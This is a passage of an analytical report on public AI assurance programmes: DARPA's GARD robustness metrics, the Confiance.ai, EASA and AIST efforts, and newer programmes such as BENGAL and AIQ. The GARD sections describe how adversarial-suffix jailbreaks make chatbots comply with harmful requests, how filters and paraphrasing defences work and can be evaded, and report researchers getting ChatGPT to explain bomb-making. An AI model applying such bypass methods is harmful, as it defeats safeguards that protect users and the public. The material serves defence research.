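The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares this recovery with what the existing defence achieves:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A DFOM of 1 means the attack no longer does any damage, and a DIBD above 1 means the new defence beats the baseline defence. DARPA wanted both measures because some scenarios are much harder to defend than others. A DFOM of 0.5 might be excellent in one scenario and poor in another, whereas DIBD partly accounts for difficulty because the baseline faces the same attack.

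The solicitation named the Madry defence, a form of adversarial training, as an example of a baseline. In such training, engineers generate adversarial examples while they train the model and teach it to label them correctly. The method was slow, and it protected a model only against the kind of alteration it had trained on.

The new defences had to exceed these values:

| Phase | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
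|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

Suppose an image classifier is 90 percent accurate. An attack cuts this to 10 percent, an existing defence brings it back to 35 percent, and a new one brings it to 62 percent. Then

DFOM = (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.65

DIBD = (0.62 − 0.10) / (0.35 − 0.10) = 2.08

The new defence is twice as good as the old one, so it meets the Phase 2 target for DIBD. It misses the DFOM target of 0.7, which would require an accuracy above 66 percent.

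The final DFOM target also limited how much ordinary accuracy a defence could lose, although neither formula measures that loss directly. For this classifier, a DFOM above 0.95 requires more than 86 percent accuracy under attack. A defended model is rarely more accurate under attack than without one, so its ordinary accuracy would also have to be at least about 86 percent. This was demanding, because adversarial training usually makes a model noticeably less accurate on normal pictures.

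### When a DIBD of 100 is possible

The final DIBD target for sound and video looks extraordinary beside the target of 3 for images. Write *b* for the share of the lost accuracy that the existing defence recovers:

*b* = (B − P) / (N − P)

Dividing DFOM by *b* gives DIBD. If the new defence can't make the model more accurate under attack than it was without one, M is at most N and DFOM is at most 1. Therefore

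DIBD ≤ 1 / *b*

A DIBD above 100 is possible only if *b* is below 0.01, meaning that the existing defence recovers less than 1 percent of the lost accuracy. The final image target is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than a third. In the example above it recovers 31 percent, so the target would be just achievable.

With such a weak baseline, a few test cases can decide the result. Suppose a system recognises 900 of 1,000 recordings correctly, but only 100 under attack. The existing defence raises this to 104 and the team's new one to 870. The new defence has a DFOM of 0.96 and a DIBD of 770/4, or about 193. If the existing defence had got 108 recordings right, the DIBD would have been 770/8, or about 96, and the team would have missed the target even though its own defence was just as good.

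DARPA may have expected very weak baselines for audio. It wrote in the solicitation that far less research had been done on attacking audio models than image models, and that nobody had yet published physical attacks on audio or defences against them. A defence borrowed from image models might well have recovered almost nothing. But if the testers had adopted a decent audio defence from anyone else as the baseline, the target would have been impossible to meet.

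The solicitation also left some doubt about what counted as success. Scores vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA required the target values to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results. Taken literally, this means only the best tenth of samples have to reach the target, but DARPA may have meant that 90 percent should, which is far harder. The defence with an overall DFOM of 0.65 could easily pass on the literal reading but would certainly fail on the stricter one.

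DARPA planned to consider the numerical targets alongside other measures, such as computing effort, energy use and false alarms, rather than treat them as a simple pass mark. A team could exceed a target with a defence too slow to be practical.

### New attacks, but the same kinds of system

Because a fixed list of attacks would have quickly gone out of date, GARD covered every attack already published and "any attacks published during the program's four-year duration". The testbed's builders would add new attacks as they appeared and adapt them to the test scenarios. The teams could not invent attacks to advance their research.

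This was a sensible way to keep the tests current, but published attacks are usually not designed for new defences, and many defences fail once an attacker studies them. Bruce Draper, who took over as programme manager, was aware of this problem and stressed in an announcement by DARPA (2021) that people trust a system when they know a skilled evaluator has tested it. According to the announcement, researchers often expected a defence to work against a wide range of attacks, only to find that a small variation defeated it.

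The rule also did not update the kinds of system under test. The testbed had to support images, sound and video. In July 2023, month 44 of the solicitation's schedule, researchers published an automated method for bypassing chatbots' safeguards. The method manipulates the model's input, so it arguably fitted GARD's definition of a deception attack, but the solicitation did not require any tests on text, where the method could have been used.

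### What the programme produced

By December 2021, GARD's researchers had released a set of free tools for testing defences:

- **Armory** is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks and lets researchers vary the scenario.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library of attacks and defences. It began outside GARD, and the programme extended it.
- **APRICOT** is a dataset for studying physical patches that fool models into missing or misidentifying objects.
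- **The Google Research Self-Study repository** contains defences that are known to be broken, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

These tools at least partly meet GARD's objective of producing an evaluation framework, but they don't show how well the programme's own defences worked. In *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), Draper still called techniques for defending trained models "brand new".

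Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, made the strongest official claim in March 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quotes him as saying that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks. Researchers at Google had helped to develop some of the algorithms. State-of-the-art defences are the best available, but they may still fall far short of a DFOM of 0.95.

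Judging by independent research on image classifiers, it seems unlikely that any team met the Phase 3 image target against strong white-box attacks in general, though one may have met it in an easier scenario. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that perfect robustness to white-box attacks was still elusive, even when the attacker could make only small changes. Their paper appeared in month 46 of GARD's planned 48. In 2025, Rando and colleagues also considered the problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved. How the teams scored in DARPA's own evaluations isn't established.

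### Old defences on new models

Jain and colleagues, all but one of them from the University of Maryland, tested the main types of defence from image research on chatbots. The attack they used adds apparently meaningless text to a harmful request. A program searches for text that makes the model comply when it would otherwise refuse.

One defence exploits the fact that such strings look like gibberish. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, so a filter can measure how surprising a prompt is:

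surprise = −[ln *p*(token 1) + … + ln *p*(token *n*)] / *n*

The score is about 3.0 if a typical token has a probability of 1 in 20, and about 8.5 if the probability is 1 in 5,000. The researchers blocked any prompt that scored higher than every request in a set of ordinary harmful requests without added strings. This stopped nearly every attack on all five models they tested.

The basic filter also rejected 6 percent of harmless requests on average, and a stricter version, which checked the prompt in short stretches, rejected 9 percent. Jain and colleagues considered that too many for a chatbot to refuse outright, but suggested that the filter could send suspicious prompts for further checks.

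An attacker who knows about the filter can search for strings that read more naturally. Attackers of image models usually meet this kind of extra requirement easily. Here, the attack soon became no more effective than simply making the harmful request, because the search program could not find strings that both read naturally and made the model comply.

The researchers also had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model, which usually removed the added string. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests. The last column applies GARD's DFOM formula to these results, with the refusal rate in place of accuracy.

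| Model | No attack | Attack | Attack with paraphrasing | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5% | 79% | 5% | 1.00 |
| Guanaco | 31% | 96% | 33% | 0.97 |
| Alpaca | 95% | 96% | 88% | 8.0 |

For Vicuna and Guanaco, this simple defence would have exceeded GARD's final DFOM target. The result for Alpaca can't be meaningfully read as a share of recovered accuracy. Alpaca complied with nearly every harmful request even without an attack, so the attack could reduce its accuracy only slightly, and the formula divides by that loss, 0.01. ChatGPT also refused to paraphrase some of the requests, which left the model safer under attack than it had been without one. M was therefore greater than N, which is unlikely with an image classifier but quite possible when the defence is a second AI system with its own safeguards.

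There is also reason to be cautious about the two high scores. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so they didn't measure whether the reply was harmful. Paraphrasing reduced the quality of the models' answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10 percent. When Jain and colleagues assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the paraphrasing model, they found an input that made it reproduce the harmful string exactly. GARD's Phase 3 called for white-box attackers of this kind.

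Adversarial training, which GARD had suggested as a baseline defence, did very badly. An attack on an image takes only a few calculations to generate, so engineers can produce new ones throughout training, but an attack on a chatbot could take hours on several processors. The researchers instead trained Alpaca to refuse harmful requests that people had written. The attack still worked 95 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent before. Training on human-written requests was only a rough substitute for adversarial training, but with a baseline that weak, even a DIBD of 100 might not have been hard to reach.

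A third type of defence splits words into smaller pieces to disrupt the added string. It cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79 to 52 percent, but it also made the model slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that contained no attack.

### Whether the old standard still made sense

Image researchers usually limit an attacker to changes a person wouldn't notice. Jain and colleagues argue that this makes little sense for chatbots, since nobody inspects a prompt before the model processes it. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. The text attacks of 2023 needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images, so a defence that increased that amount several times over could be useful.

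They also question the focus on white-box attackers. The models behind many commercial systems are secret, and an attacker who has the weights can retrain the model instead of devising a clever prompt. They think the usual standard had kept academics working on parts of the problem that "have now outlived their usefulness".

GARD had anticipated some of this. In its solicitation, DARPA criticised researchers for assuming attackers with unlimited resources and asked teams to report how much computation every attack and defence required. The programme also included attackers who knew almost nothing about the model, but it made white-box attacks the final test. There is a good argument for that choice, since a defence that works only because attacks require a lot of computation can fail as soon as somebody finds a more efficient one. Jain and colleagues acknowledged that the weakness of text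 attacks "may rapidly change", and that better search programs would make chatbots about as hard to defend as image classifiers.

### Who paid for the work on chatbots

Tom Goldstein, the study's last-listed author, was a leading member of the Maryland team that had received $3.1 million from GARD. When UMIACS announced the award, it listed copyright filters, terrorist-detection systems and tools for authenticating images, video and audio among the systems it described as vulnerable. Near the end of GARD's planned schedule, Goldstein was working on chatbots, though it isn't established that GARD paid for that work.

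By October 2023, DARPA was funding some research on LLMs. On October 31, programme manager Alvaro Velasquez told a defence industry symposium that LLMs were "a lot easier to attack than they are to defend". The Washington Times (2023) reported that researchers he had funded "under one of my programs" had got past ChatGPT's safeguards and made it explain how to build a bomb.

He didn't name the programme. The article mentions that he managed Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, another DARPA effort, and doesn't mention GARD. He seems to have had some role in GARD, since ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) attributes its description of the programme to him. But GARD's rules barred its teams from inventing attacks, so if the method he described was new, it would have fitted better in a different programme.

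Velasquez's remark is compatible with the results from Maryland, though it sounds more pessimistic. He was talking about getting past the safeguards of a commercial chatbot, while Jain and colleagues added new defences to small open models and tested them against an attack that was only about two months old.

### The budget and the handover

The Defense Department's budget books describe GARD more broadly than the solicitation does. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) gives the aim as making AI and machine-learning systems "more robust in the presence of deceptive data and adversarial attack", and doesn't mention images or classifiers. It lists $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and requests $17.2 million for fiscal 2020, when the teams were to start developing defences and a testbed.

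A later budget passage, which DefenseScoop quoted in March 2024, puts more emphasis on possible military consequences, such as attackers taking control of autonomous systems or altering the conclusions of decision-support software. The goal is still to produce AI systems "suitable for use in adversarial environments". Neither passage mentions language models, but they are several years apart and the wording may have changed in between.

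The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending roughly on schedule. A 48-month programme that started in December 2019 would finish in November 2023, two months into fiscal 2024, so these requests aren't evidence that DARPA cut GARD short because of LLMs.

By March 2024, DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. Turek said the office could adapt them to military needs and make them widely available. His examples of the threat were still a sticker that hides an object from a camera and a tank that a model mistakes for a school bus. DARPA has since returned to the security of AI on the battlefield with a programme called SABER. It published the solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, in March 2025.

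### Goals that stood still

Public descriptions of GARD barely changed. In May 2022, a page from the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), gave the goals in nearly the same words as the solicitation: a theoretical foundation, defences against broad categories of attack, and realistic tests. In late 2025, the programme's own web page, DARPA's *GARD*, still described attacks that deceive "an ML classifier". That page may be out of date, but none of these documents mentions a move to language models.

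The numerical targets expired. They had always applied to images, sound and video, so the arrival of chatbots didn't change what a DFOM of 0.95 on images meant.

In 2019, defending "machine learning systems" against deceptive inputs mostly meant defending systems that recognise things. By the end of 2023 it also meant defending chatbots, but the programme's compulsory tests still covered only images, sound and video, so they covered less of the broader goal. DARPA's solicitation had made text optional from the start and never promised to secure language models, but the description that went to Congress contained no such limit. If GARD did fund research on chatbots in its last year, its researchers adapted to the change faster than DARPA updated the programme's goals.

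## Programmes outside the United States: Confiance.ai, EASA's roadmap and AIST's guideline

Outside the United States, public bodies took up AI assurance at about the same time as DARPA and IARPA, but in different ways. France funded a research programme called Confiance.ai. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft and aviation equipment, published a timetable for guidance and rules. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) wrote a voluntary guideline for companies and kept revising it. DARPA could leave GARD's goals unchanged because the programme was about to end, but a regulator has no end date, and companies may follow a published guideline for years.

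### Confiance.ai and its industrial problems

The French government began preparing Confiance.ai in 2019 and launched it in 2021, with a budget of €45 million over four years. Its 13 founding members included Airbus, Renault, Thales and Air Liquide, and the research institute IRT SystemX led the work. The partners wanted AI that engineers could trust in critical systems, such as vehicles and industrial plants, where a failure can hurt people or stop production.

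The companies supplied their own problems, and in October 2021 the trade outlet ActuIA listed the first six: understanding scenes from a camera, inspecting welds, forecasting gas demand, interpreting aerial photographs, visually inspecting products on a production line, and helping drones avoid collisions. Four of these are image recognition, and none requires a system to generate text. The partners later tried their methods on more than a dozen use cases, including autonomous landing and predictive maintenance. One of them, sentiment analysis, involved text, but it is the same kind of classification task that TrojAI began its language work with.

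In March 2024, IRT SystemX (2024) presented the main results of Confiance.ai, which were a method for the whole development process and a catalogue of tools. By its end, the programme had produced more than 130 guidelines and about 50 tools. For verification, it adopted assurance cases, the structured safety arguments that DARPA's Assured Autonomy also used. IRT Saint Exupéry, a partner institute, describes the approach as breaking a property down into parts that are easier to demonstrate.

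Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that at most one weld in 10,000 leaves the factory with an undetected defect. If 1 percent of welds are defective, the inspection system can miss at most 1 percent of the defects, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Engineers can then split the claim into smaller ones: the camera takes a sharp picture of every weld, the test pictures include every known type of defect, the classifier misses no more than 1 percent of defects, and the line stops if the camera fails. Each needs its own evidence, and a weak claim is easy to spot.

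The claim that an LLM writes correct repair instructions is much harder to split up like this. Most of the assurance case would have to depend on checks around the model, such as a technician's approval of each step.

ChatGPT came out about halfway through Confiance.ai. It is unclear whether the programme worked on LLMs before it ended in September 2024. IRT SystemX's *Trustworthy AI* lists generative AI, which includes LLMs, as a subject of the new research that followed. The members had announced a foundation to maintain the programme's results, and the European Trustworthy AI Association now maintains them. According to ActuIA, the partners also planned to continue the research and promote industrial use of the results across Europe.

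Confiance.ai's goal for critical industrial systems expired, though most of the problems its members had chosen from their own factories and vehicles remained after chatbots arrived. IRT SystemX had also said that companies in any business could apply the method to systems that learn from data. That broader promise had narrowed by 2024, because many companies' only AI was a chatbot.

### EASA's dates in 2020 and 2023

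EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020) sorted AI in aviation into three levels. At Level 1, AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, the person and the AI share the work, and the person supervises. At Level 3, the AI acts largely on its own. EASA planned to publish initial guidance for each level, then a final version. *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) kept this structure but changed some dates.

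| Step | 2020 plan | 2023 plan | What EASA published |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guidance, Level 1 | 2021 | 2021 | December 2021 |
| First guidance, Level 2 | 2022 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023, final text in March 2024 |
| First guidance, Level 3 | 2024 | 2025 | Draft in June 2026 |
| Final guidance, Levels 1 and 2 | 2026 | 2026 | Draft rules in November 2025 |
| Final guidance, Level 3 | 2028 | 2028 | – |

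EASA let the early steps run late but kept the final dates. For Level 3, the original plan allowed four years between the first guidance and the final version, while the June 2026 draft allows about two. This leaves less time to learn from real projects, although EASA argued in 2023 that its ambitious first schedule had been worthwhile because it produced guidance in time for the first applicants.

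The industry's forecasts, which EASA printed beside its own deadlines, slipped much further. In 2020, the major manufacturers expected single-pilot airliners in 2030 and autonomous ones in 2035. By 2023, those dates had moved to about 2035 and some time after 2050. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but it evidently didn't make aviation companies expect approval of an autonomous airliner any sooner.

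EASA had planned to amend the roadmap every year but took more than three years to replace it, writing that the scope and plan had "remained valid" in the meantime. One main reason for the update was that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, because it was difficult to meet aviation's safety standards with machine learning. The 2020 roadmap had concentrated on machine learning, and the new one added knowledge-based, statistical and hybrid methods. EASA used ChatGPT to help draft the new roadmap's passage on the EU's AI strategy, which human readers then corrected.

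### Which kinds of learning the guidance covers

EASA explains what it may require of applicants in a series of non-binding concept papers. The papers classify machine learning by how engineers train the model. In supervised learning, the model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions and learns from the rewards it receives.

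The first paper, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, came out in December 2021. The February 2023 draft of its successor, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, still covered only supervised learning, and EASA promised to add unsupervised and reinforcement learning in the next release. The final version, from March 2024, contains a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning, but EASA postponed reinforcement learning again.

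LLMs don't fit this scheme well, because training one usually combines unlabelled text, example answers and rewards for responses that people prefer, which comes close to all three kinds of learning. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would classify LLMs as hybrid AI, which the paper did not yet cover. This classification is odd because an LLM is a deep neural network, and deep learning was within the paper's scope. An applicant could therefore have been unsure whether the guidance applied.

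EASA then began to turn the guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, take the March 2024 paper as the basis. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, partly to bring aviation rules into line with the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA will extend it later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI. This list of techniques is quite specific, although Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the requirements as independent of technology, which may be fair to the parts on human oversight and transparency.

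Seven months later, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper. The agency's announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic (knowledge-based) AI and Level 3 as additions, but doesn't mention LLMs. A blog post on the draft's opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that LLMs are now explicitly in scope. According to the post, EASA would allow off-the-shelf models for less critical functions after careful evaluation, but would still exclude artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any task, because nobody can certify it at present.

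| Document | Kinds of AI covered | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft second paper, February 2023 | Supervised learning | Outside the scope |
| Final second paper, March 2024 | Supervised learning, first objectives for unsupervised learning | To follow, as hybrid AI |
| Rule proposal, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning | To follow |
| Draft third paper, June 2026 | Also reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Included with strict limits, according to mefby |

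EASA has openly widened its goal twice, so the goal counts as rewritten under the definitions used for the American programmes. The rules lag behind the goal because EASA based them on a 2024 paper. In late 2026, an applicant can find draft advice on LLMs but no proposed rules for them. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still listed LLMs among the emerging technologies it wanted to discuss with other authorities and industry.

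### Defining where a learned component may work

EASA wants applicants to define in advance the conditions in which a learned component may operate. Engineers can trace ordinary code back to written requirements, but for a trained network they must rely on the data, and nobody can judge whether the data are complete without knowing which conditions the data should represent.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA divides this definition into two parts. The operational domain (OD) describes where the whole system will work. The operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions for the component that contains the model, in enough detail for engineers to choose training data. For an imaginary camera system that finds the runway as an airliner approaches, the process might go like this:

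1. The engineers set the OD: approaches to paved runways between dawn and dusk, in nothing worse than moderate rain.
2. They translate it into an ODD with measurable conditions. There are four bands of distance, three of visibility and three of light, and the runway is wet or dry. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.
3. They collect training and test pictures that represent these conditions.
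4. In flight, a monitor checks that the conditions are still inside the ODD. If they aren't, the system warns the pilots and stops giving advice.

The third step is harder than it looks because four pictures can include every individual value but still leave at least 68 combinations untested. Even a larger collection might have many pictures taken in mist and many at dusk but none in mist at dusk.

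Testing each combination also takes many pictures. A component that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 30,000 pictures without an error for each combination, or nearly 2.2 million in total. Adding one more condition with five values, such as the type of runway lighting, would raise the total to almost 11 million.

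Stefani et al. (2026), writing about aircraft collision-avoidance systems, point out that an applicant has to demonstrate that the ODD is complete. EASA acknowledged in its 2023 roadmap that an ODD is difficult to capture for inputs with many dimensions, such as camera images. An ODD can also omit conditions that nobody thought to list. A picture can fall within the 72 combinations and still show fresh tar repairs that the network mistakes for runway markings. The proofs about the taxiing network TaxiNet had a similar gap, since they covered only the images that a generator could draw.

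Werner (2026), of the German Aerospace Center, found in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets high-level objectives but offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into evidence about the component. Companies therefore still have to work out much of the method themselves, even for small networks.

It isn't clear what the operating conditions would be for a general-purpose chatbot. Engineers could list topics, languages and prompt lengths, but the chatbot's answer also depends on the wording, the earlier conversation and what the user is trying to do. By contrast, an LLM that only summarises official notices to pilots would receive text in a standard format about a limited range of subjects. The applicant could write a reasonable ODD for it, but would probably still have no access to the data another company had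 used to train the model.

EASA also limits how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation engineers give software an assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, where the effects would be minor. In 2024, EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning only below level B, and unsupervised learning only at level D. For the most critical functions, it had no accepted way for applicants to meet some of its objectives. One gap in unsupervised learning concerned generalisation bounds, which are calculated limits on how much worse a model may do on new data than on the data used to develop it.

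### AIST's second guideline

AIST began its work on the quality of machine learning with a year of preliminary research in fiscal 2018. It then ran a project from fiscal 2019 to 2023 for NEDO, a Japanese agency that funds industrial technology. A committee of specialists from companies and universities wrote the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which first came out in 2020 and had a new edition in each of the next three years.

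AIST published the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), that December. Its requirements apply only to companies that choose to adopt it. According to the OECD's *ML Quality Management Guideline* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, a company sets goals for safety, performance and fairness based on the kind of product, then pursues them by managing the development process and evaluating the system.

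The fourth edition came out when ChatGPT was a year old. On May 26, 2025, AIST published a separate document on generative AI, *生成 AI 品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), or *Generative AI Quality Management Guideline*, rather than covering the subject in a fifth edition. The same committee compiled it, again for voluntary use. The forewords are similar, but the older one addresses companies that lead the development of systems using machine learning, while the newer one addresses those that do the same with generative AI.

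With a separate guideline, a company that inspects welds can keep using the older document without reading about chatbots, and AIST does not have to broaden each definition to cover both uses.

Fairness shows how much a definition may have to change. For a model that approves or rejects loans, a company can compare how often it approves two groups of similar applicants:

gap = (approval rate for group A) − (approval rate for group B)

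If the approval rates are 60 and 45 percent, the gap is 15 percentage points. People can count the approvals even if they disagree about how large a gap is acceptable or whether a different measure would be fairer.

Suppose an LLM writes job references. It never approves or rejects anyone, and every reference is different, so there is no rate to compare. The company needs another definition of fairness, for instance that changing only the name in a request should not make the reference weaker. To test this, it could generate references from 100 pairs of requests that differ only in the name, remove the names, and ask a reader to choose the stronger reference in each pair. If the model is fair, each group's references should be chosen about half the time. If one group's are chosen 62 times, the difference is probably not chance, because a fair model would produce a split at least that uneven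 only about 2 percent of the time.

Unlike the loan figures, this definition depends on the reader's judgement. Another reader might prefer modest references to enthusiastic ones, and the model may respond differently to the same request next time. The company therefore has to specify who judges the references, how many to generate, and how large a gap it will accept. It also has to repeat the test for other tasks, since a model that writes fair references may still give unequal advice about salaries.

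Washinmura's *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) reports that AIST, NEDO and three partners released further material in May 2026. The material covers quality management for multimodal AI, which combines inputs such as text and images, and includes a practical guide to generative AI and methods for evaluating safety in healthcare and daily life.

AIST openly adopted a wider goal, but only after the NEDO project's original goal had expired. The generative AI guideline came out more than a year after the project's last fiscal year. The change was fairly easy because the committee still existed.

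### The case for leaving generative AI out

A good argument for EASA's postponement of generative AI is that a regulator should approve only what it can test. When EASA certifies equipment, airlines and passengers rely on its judgement without seeing the evidence. An applicant usually couldn't supply that evidence for an LLM bought from another company. EASA had already taken a similar position on systems that keep learning while in use, and in both roadmaps it called such learning incompatible with current certification processes.

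Stating this exclusion openly also helps applicants. A company that wants to install an LLM in a cockpit knows that it has no route to approval yet and can plan accordingly. GARD's public descriptions were less clear about what the programme left out. The exclusion also means that makers of small networks don't have to wait for rules until someone works out how to assure LLMs.

The objection to deferring LLMs is that people will use them anyway, and they are the systems for which users most need advice. In 2020, EASA suggested that machine learning could help pilots by picking out the most important notices before a flight, such as warnings of dangerous areas. This is a reading task with modest automation, the sort of job companies now give to an LLM. The 2025 proposal would cover a small classifier that ranks the notices, but an LLM that ranks and summarises them would have to wait, even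 if it made fewer mistakes.

The argument about testing is also stronger for approvals than for guidance. In its 2024 paper, EASA warned that current technology might not be able to meet some of its objectives. It published those objectives anyway, so that companies could prepare, and refused approval for the most critical functions. It could have treated LLMs the same way two years earlier than it apparently did. With a short list of the missing evidence, researchers would have known what to work on.

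Excluding LLMs is reasonable for EASA but would have been a poor choice for AIST. Aircraft makers can't install safety equipment without approval, so leaving LLMs out of the rules mostly delays their use. Japanese companies don't need AIST's permission to put a chatbot on their websites. If AIST had stopped at its fourth edition, they would still have used generative AI, with guidance written for classifiers or with none.

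Aviation has uses of this unregulated sort too. Engineers and safety staff can ask an LLM to summarise a manual or sort incident reports without installing anything on an aircraft. EASA proposed a sensible test for tools that approved organisations use in its September 2026 conference paper. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody independently checks all of its output, but it needs qualification to a standard that matches the risk if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check.

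Suppose an LLM drafts a list of maintenance steps. If an engineer checks every step against the official manual, they should catch a mistake, and the kind of model that made it hardly matters. If the engineer only glances at the list and signs it, the organisation is relying on the LLM. The weakness of the test is that careful checking can easily turn into glancing. After 200 correct lists, few people will read the next one as carefully as the first, and the same paper warns that users may trust AI too much.

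This test would let EASA give useful advice about LLMs before it knows how to certify one. It would not settle what to do about a model in the cockpit, where pilots may have no time to check the output. Excluding such models still seems right, preferably with a date for reconsidering the exclusion. EASA set dates for each level of automation in both roadmaps but none for generative AI.

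## How later programmes were written: AIQ, BENGAL, SABER and Safeguarded AI

EASA drew up its timetable before LLMs mattered and had to fit them in later, but the designers of four research programmes launched from 2023 onwards already knew about LLMs when they wrote their plans. In the United States, IARPA's BENGAL looks for weaknesses in LLMs, DARPA's AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) tries to predict what generative models can do, and DARPA's SABER attacks the AI in military vehicles. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does, runs Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical proofs of safety.

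The table compares their original plans with those of four programmes from 2017 to 2019.

| Programme | Planned length | Type of target | Room for revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy (2017) | 48 months | Illustrative figures for each phase | Bidders proposed their own figures |
| SAIL-ON (2019) | 42 months | Ratios of an agent's score to a baseline's | DARPA could relax targets at mid-term |
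| GARD (2019) | 48 months | Fixed values for each phase | New attacks, but on the same kinds of input |
| TrojAI (2019) | 24 months | Halfway from guessing to perfection | The agencies set each stage as they went along |
| BENGAL (2023) | 24 months | Each team proposes its own | Second year optional |
| AIQ (2024) | 36 months | Predictions within 5% of test results | Any mathematical approach |
| Safeguarded AI (2024) | About 42 months | Working demonstrations with proofs | The director can stop or redirect whole parts |
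| SABER (2025) | 24 months | Improvement on a baseline from the first month | New attack techniques throughout |

The newer programmes are mostly shorter than the older ones, but the ranges overlap, and TrojAI had one of the shortest planned lengths but ran for more than twice that. Only IARPA clearly connected a programme's length with the pace of AI. In *BENGAL Program Overview*, McKinnon (2023) explained that a two-year format lets the agency make progress sooner on rapidly evolving technology such as LLMs. DARPA gave no such reason for AIQ or SABER.

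### BENGAL lets each team choose its target

IARPA's *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), a draft description of the programme, came out eleven months after ChatGPT. It lists four weaknesses that make LLMs risky for intelligence analysts:

- A model may favour one view of an event and leave out others, which misleads an analyst who doesn't notice.
- It may invent facts, which researchers call hallucination.
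- It may reveal sensitive information, or help a user work it out from several harmless facts.
- It may rely on sources that are unreliable or that somebody has deliberately poisoned.

IARPA wanted software that could check a model for such problems as a virus scanner checks a computer. It also recognised that a crude fix for hallucination can do harm. For example, an LLM's report might contain 60 statements copied from trusted documents, 25 sound inferences and 15 inventions. A rule that allows only copied statements would remove all 15 inventions, but it would also remove the 25 inferences, which may be what the analyst needed most. A fair measure therefore has to count both the inventions removed and the sound inferences lost.

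Each team proposes its own project, metrics and target values, so IARPA did not choose that measure itself. Teams also explain why their targets are difficult given the current state of research. Each team can receive up to $4 million. There are three evaluations a year, and an independent team checks the results. IARPA also required methods to work across different LLMs and different versions of them.

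With this arrangement, IARPA doesn't have to invent a single number for four very different problems. But it can't easily rank the teams, and a team has an incentive to promise something it already expects to achieve. TrojAI's halfway target was the same for everyone, so its leaderboard could show which detector was best.

BENGAL has been slow despite its short format. McKinnon expected work to start in summer 2024, and Hansen (2024) reported for the trade outlet MeriTalk that the programme had begun that year. But IARPA's programme page, *BENGAL*, now describes a two-year effort beginning in 2026. If that is right, work began more than two years after the November 2023 solicitation, a longer period than the research itself is supposed to take.

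IARPA has also dropped bias from the list of weaknesses, without giving a reason. *BENGAL* (2023), a fact sheet from December 2023, included it, but the later page lists only the other three. "Bias" is still the first word of the programme's full name. The five lead organisations are Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California, and Los Alamos National Laboratory tests their software. Assuming a 2026 start, BENGAL should run until about 2028, so it is too early to judge its results.

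### AIQ's search for a guarantee

In its solicitation for AIQ, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), DARPA wrote that current ways of assessing AI were ad hoc and that nobody had a method for guaranteeing what a system can and can't do. One consequence was a widespread belief that LLMs suddenly gain new abilities as they grow. DARPA cited research that traced these jumps to poor scoring.

Scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer has ten words and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each word right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, passes 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of the questions. At 90 percent per word it passes 35 percent, and at 95 percent it passes 60 percent.

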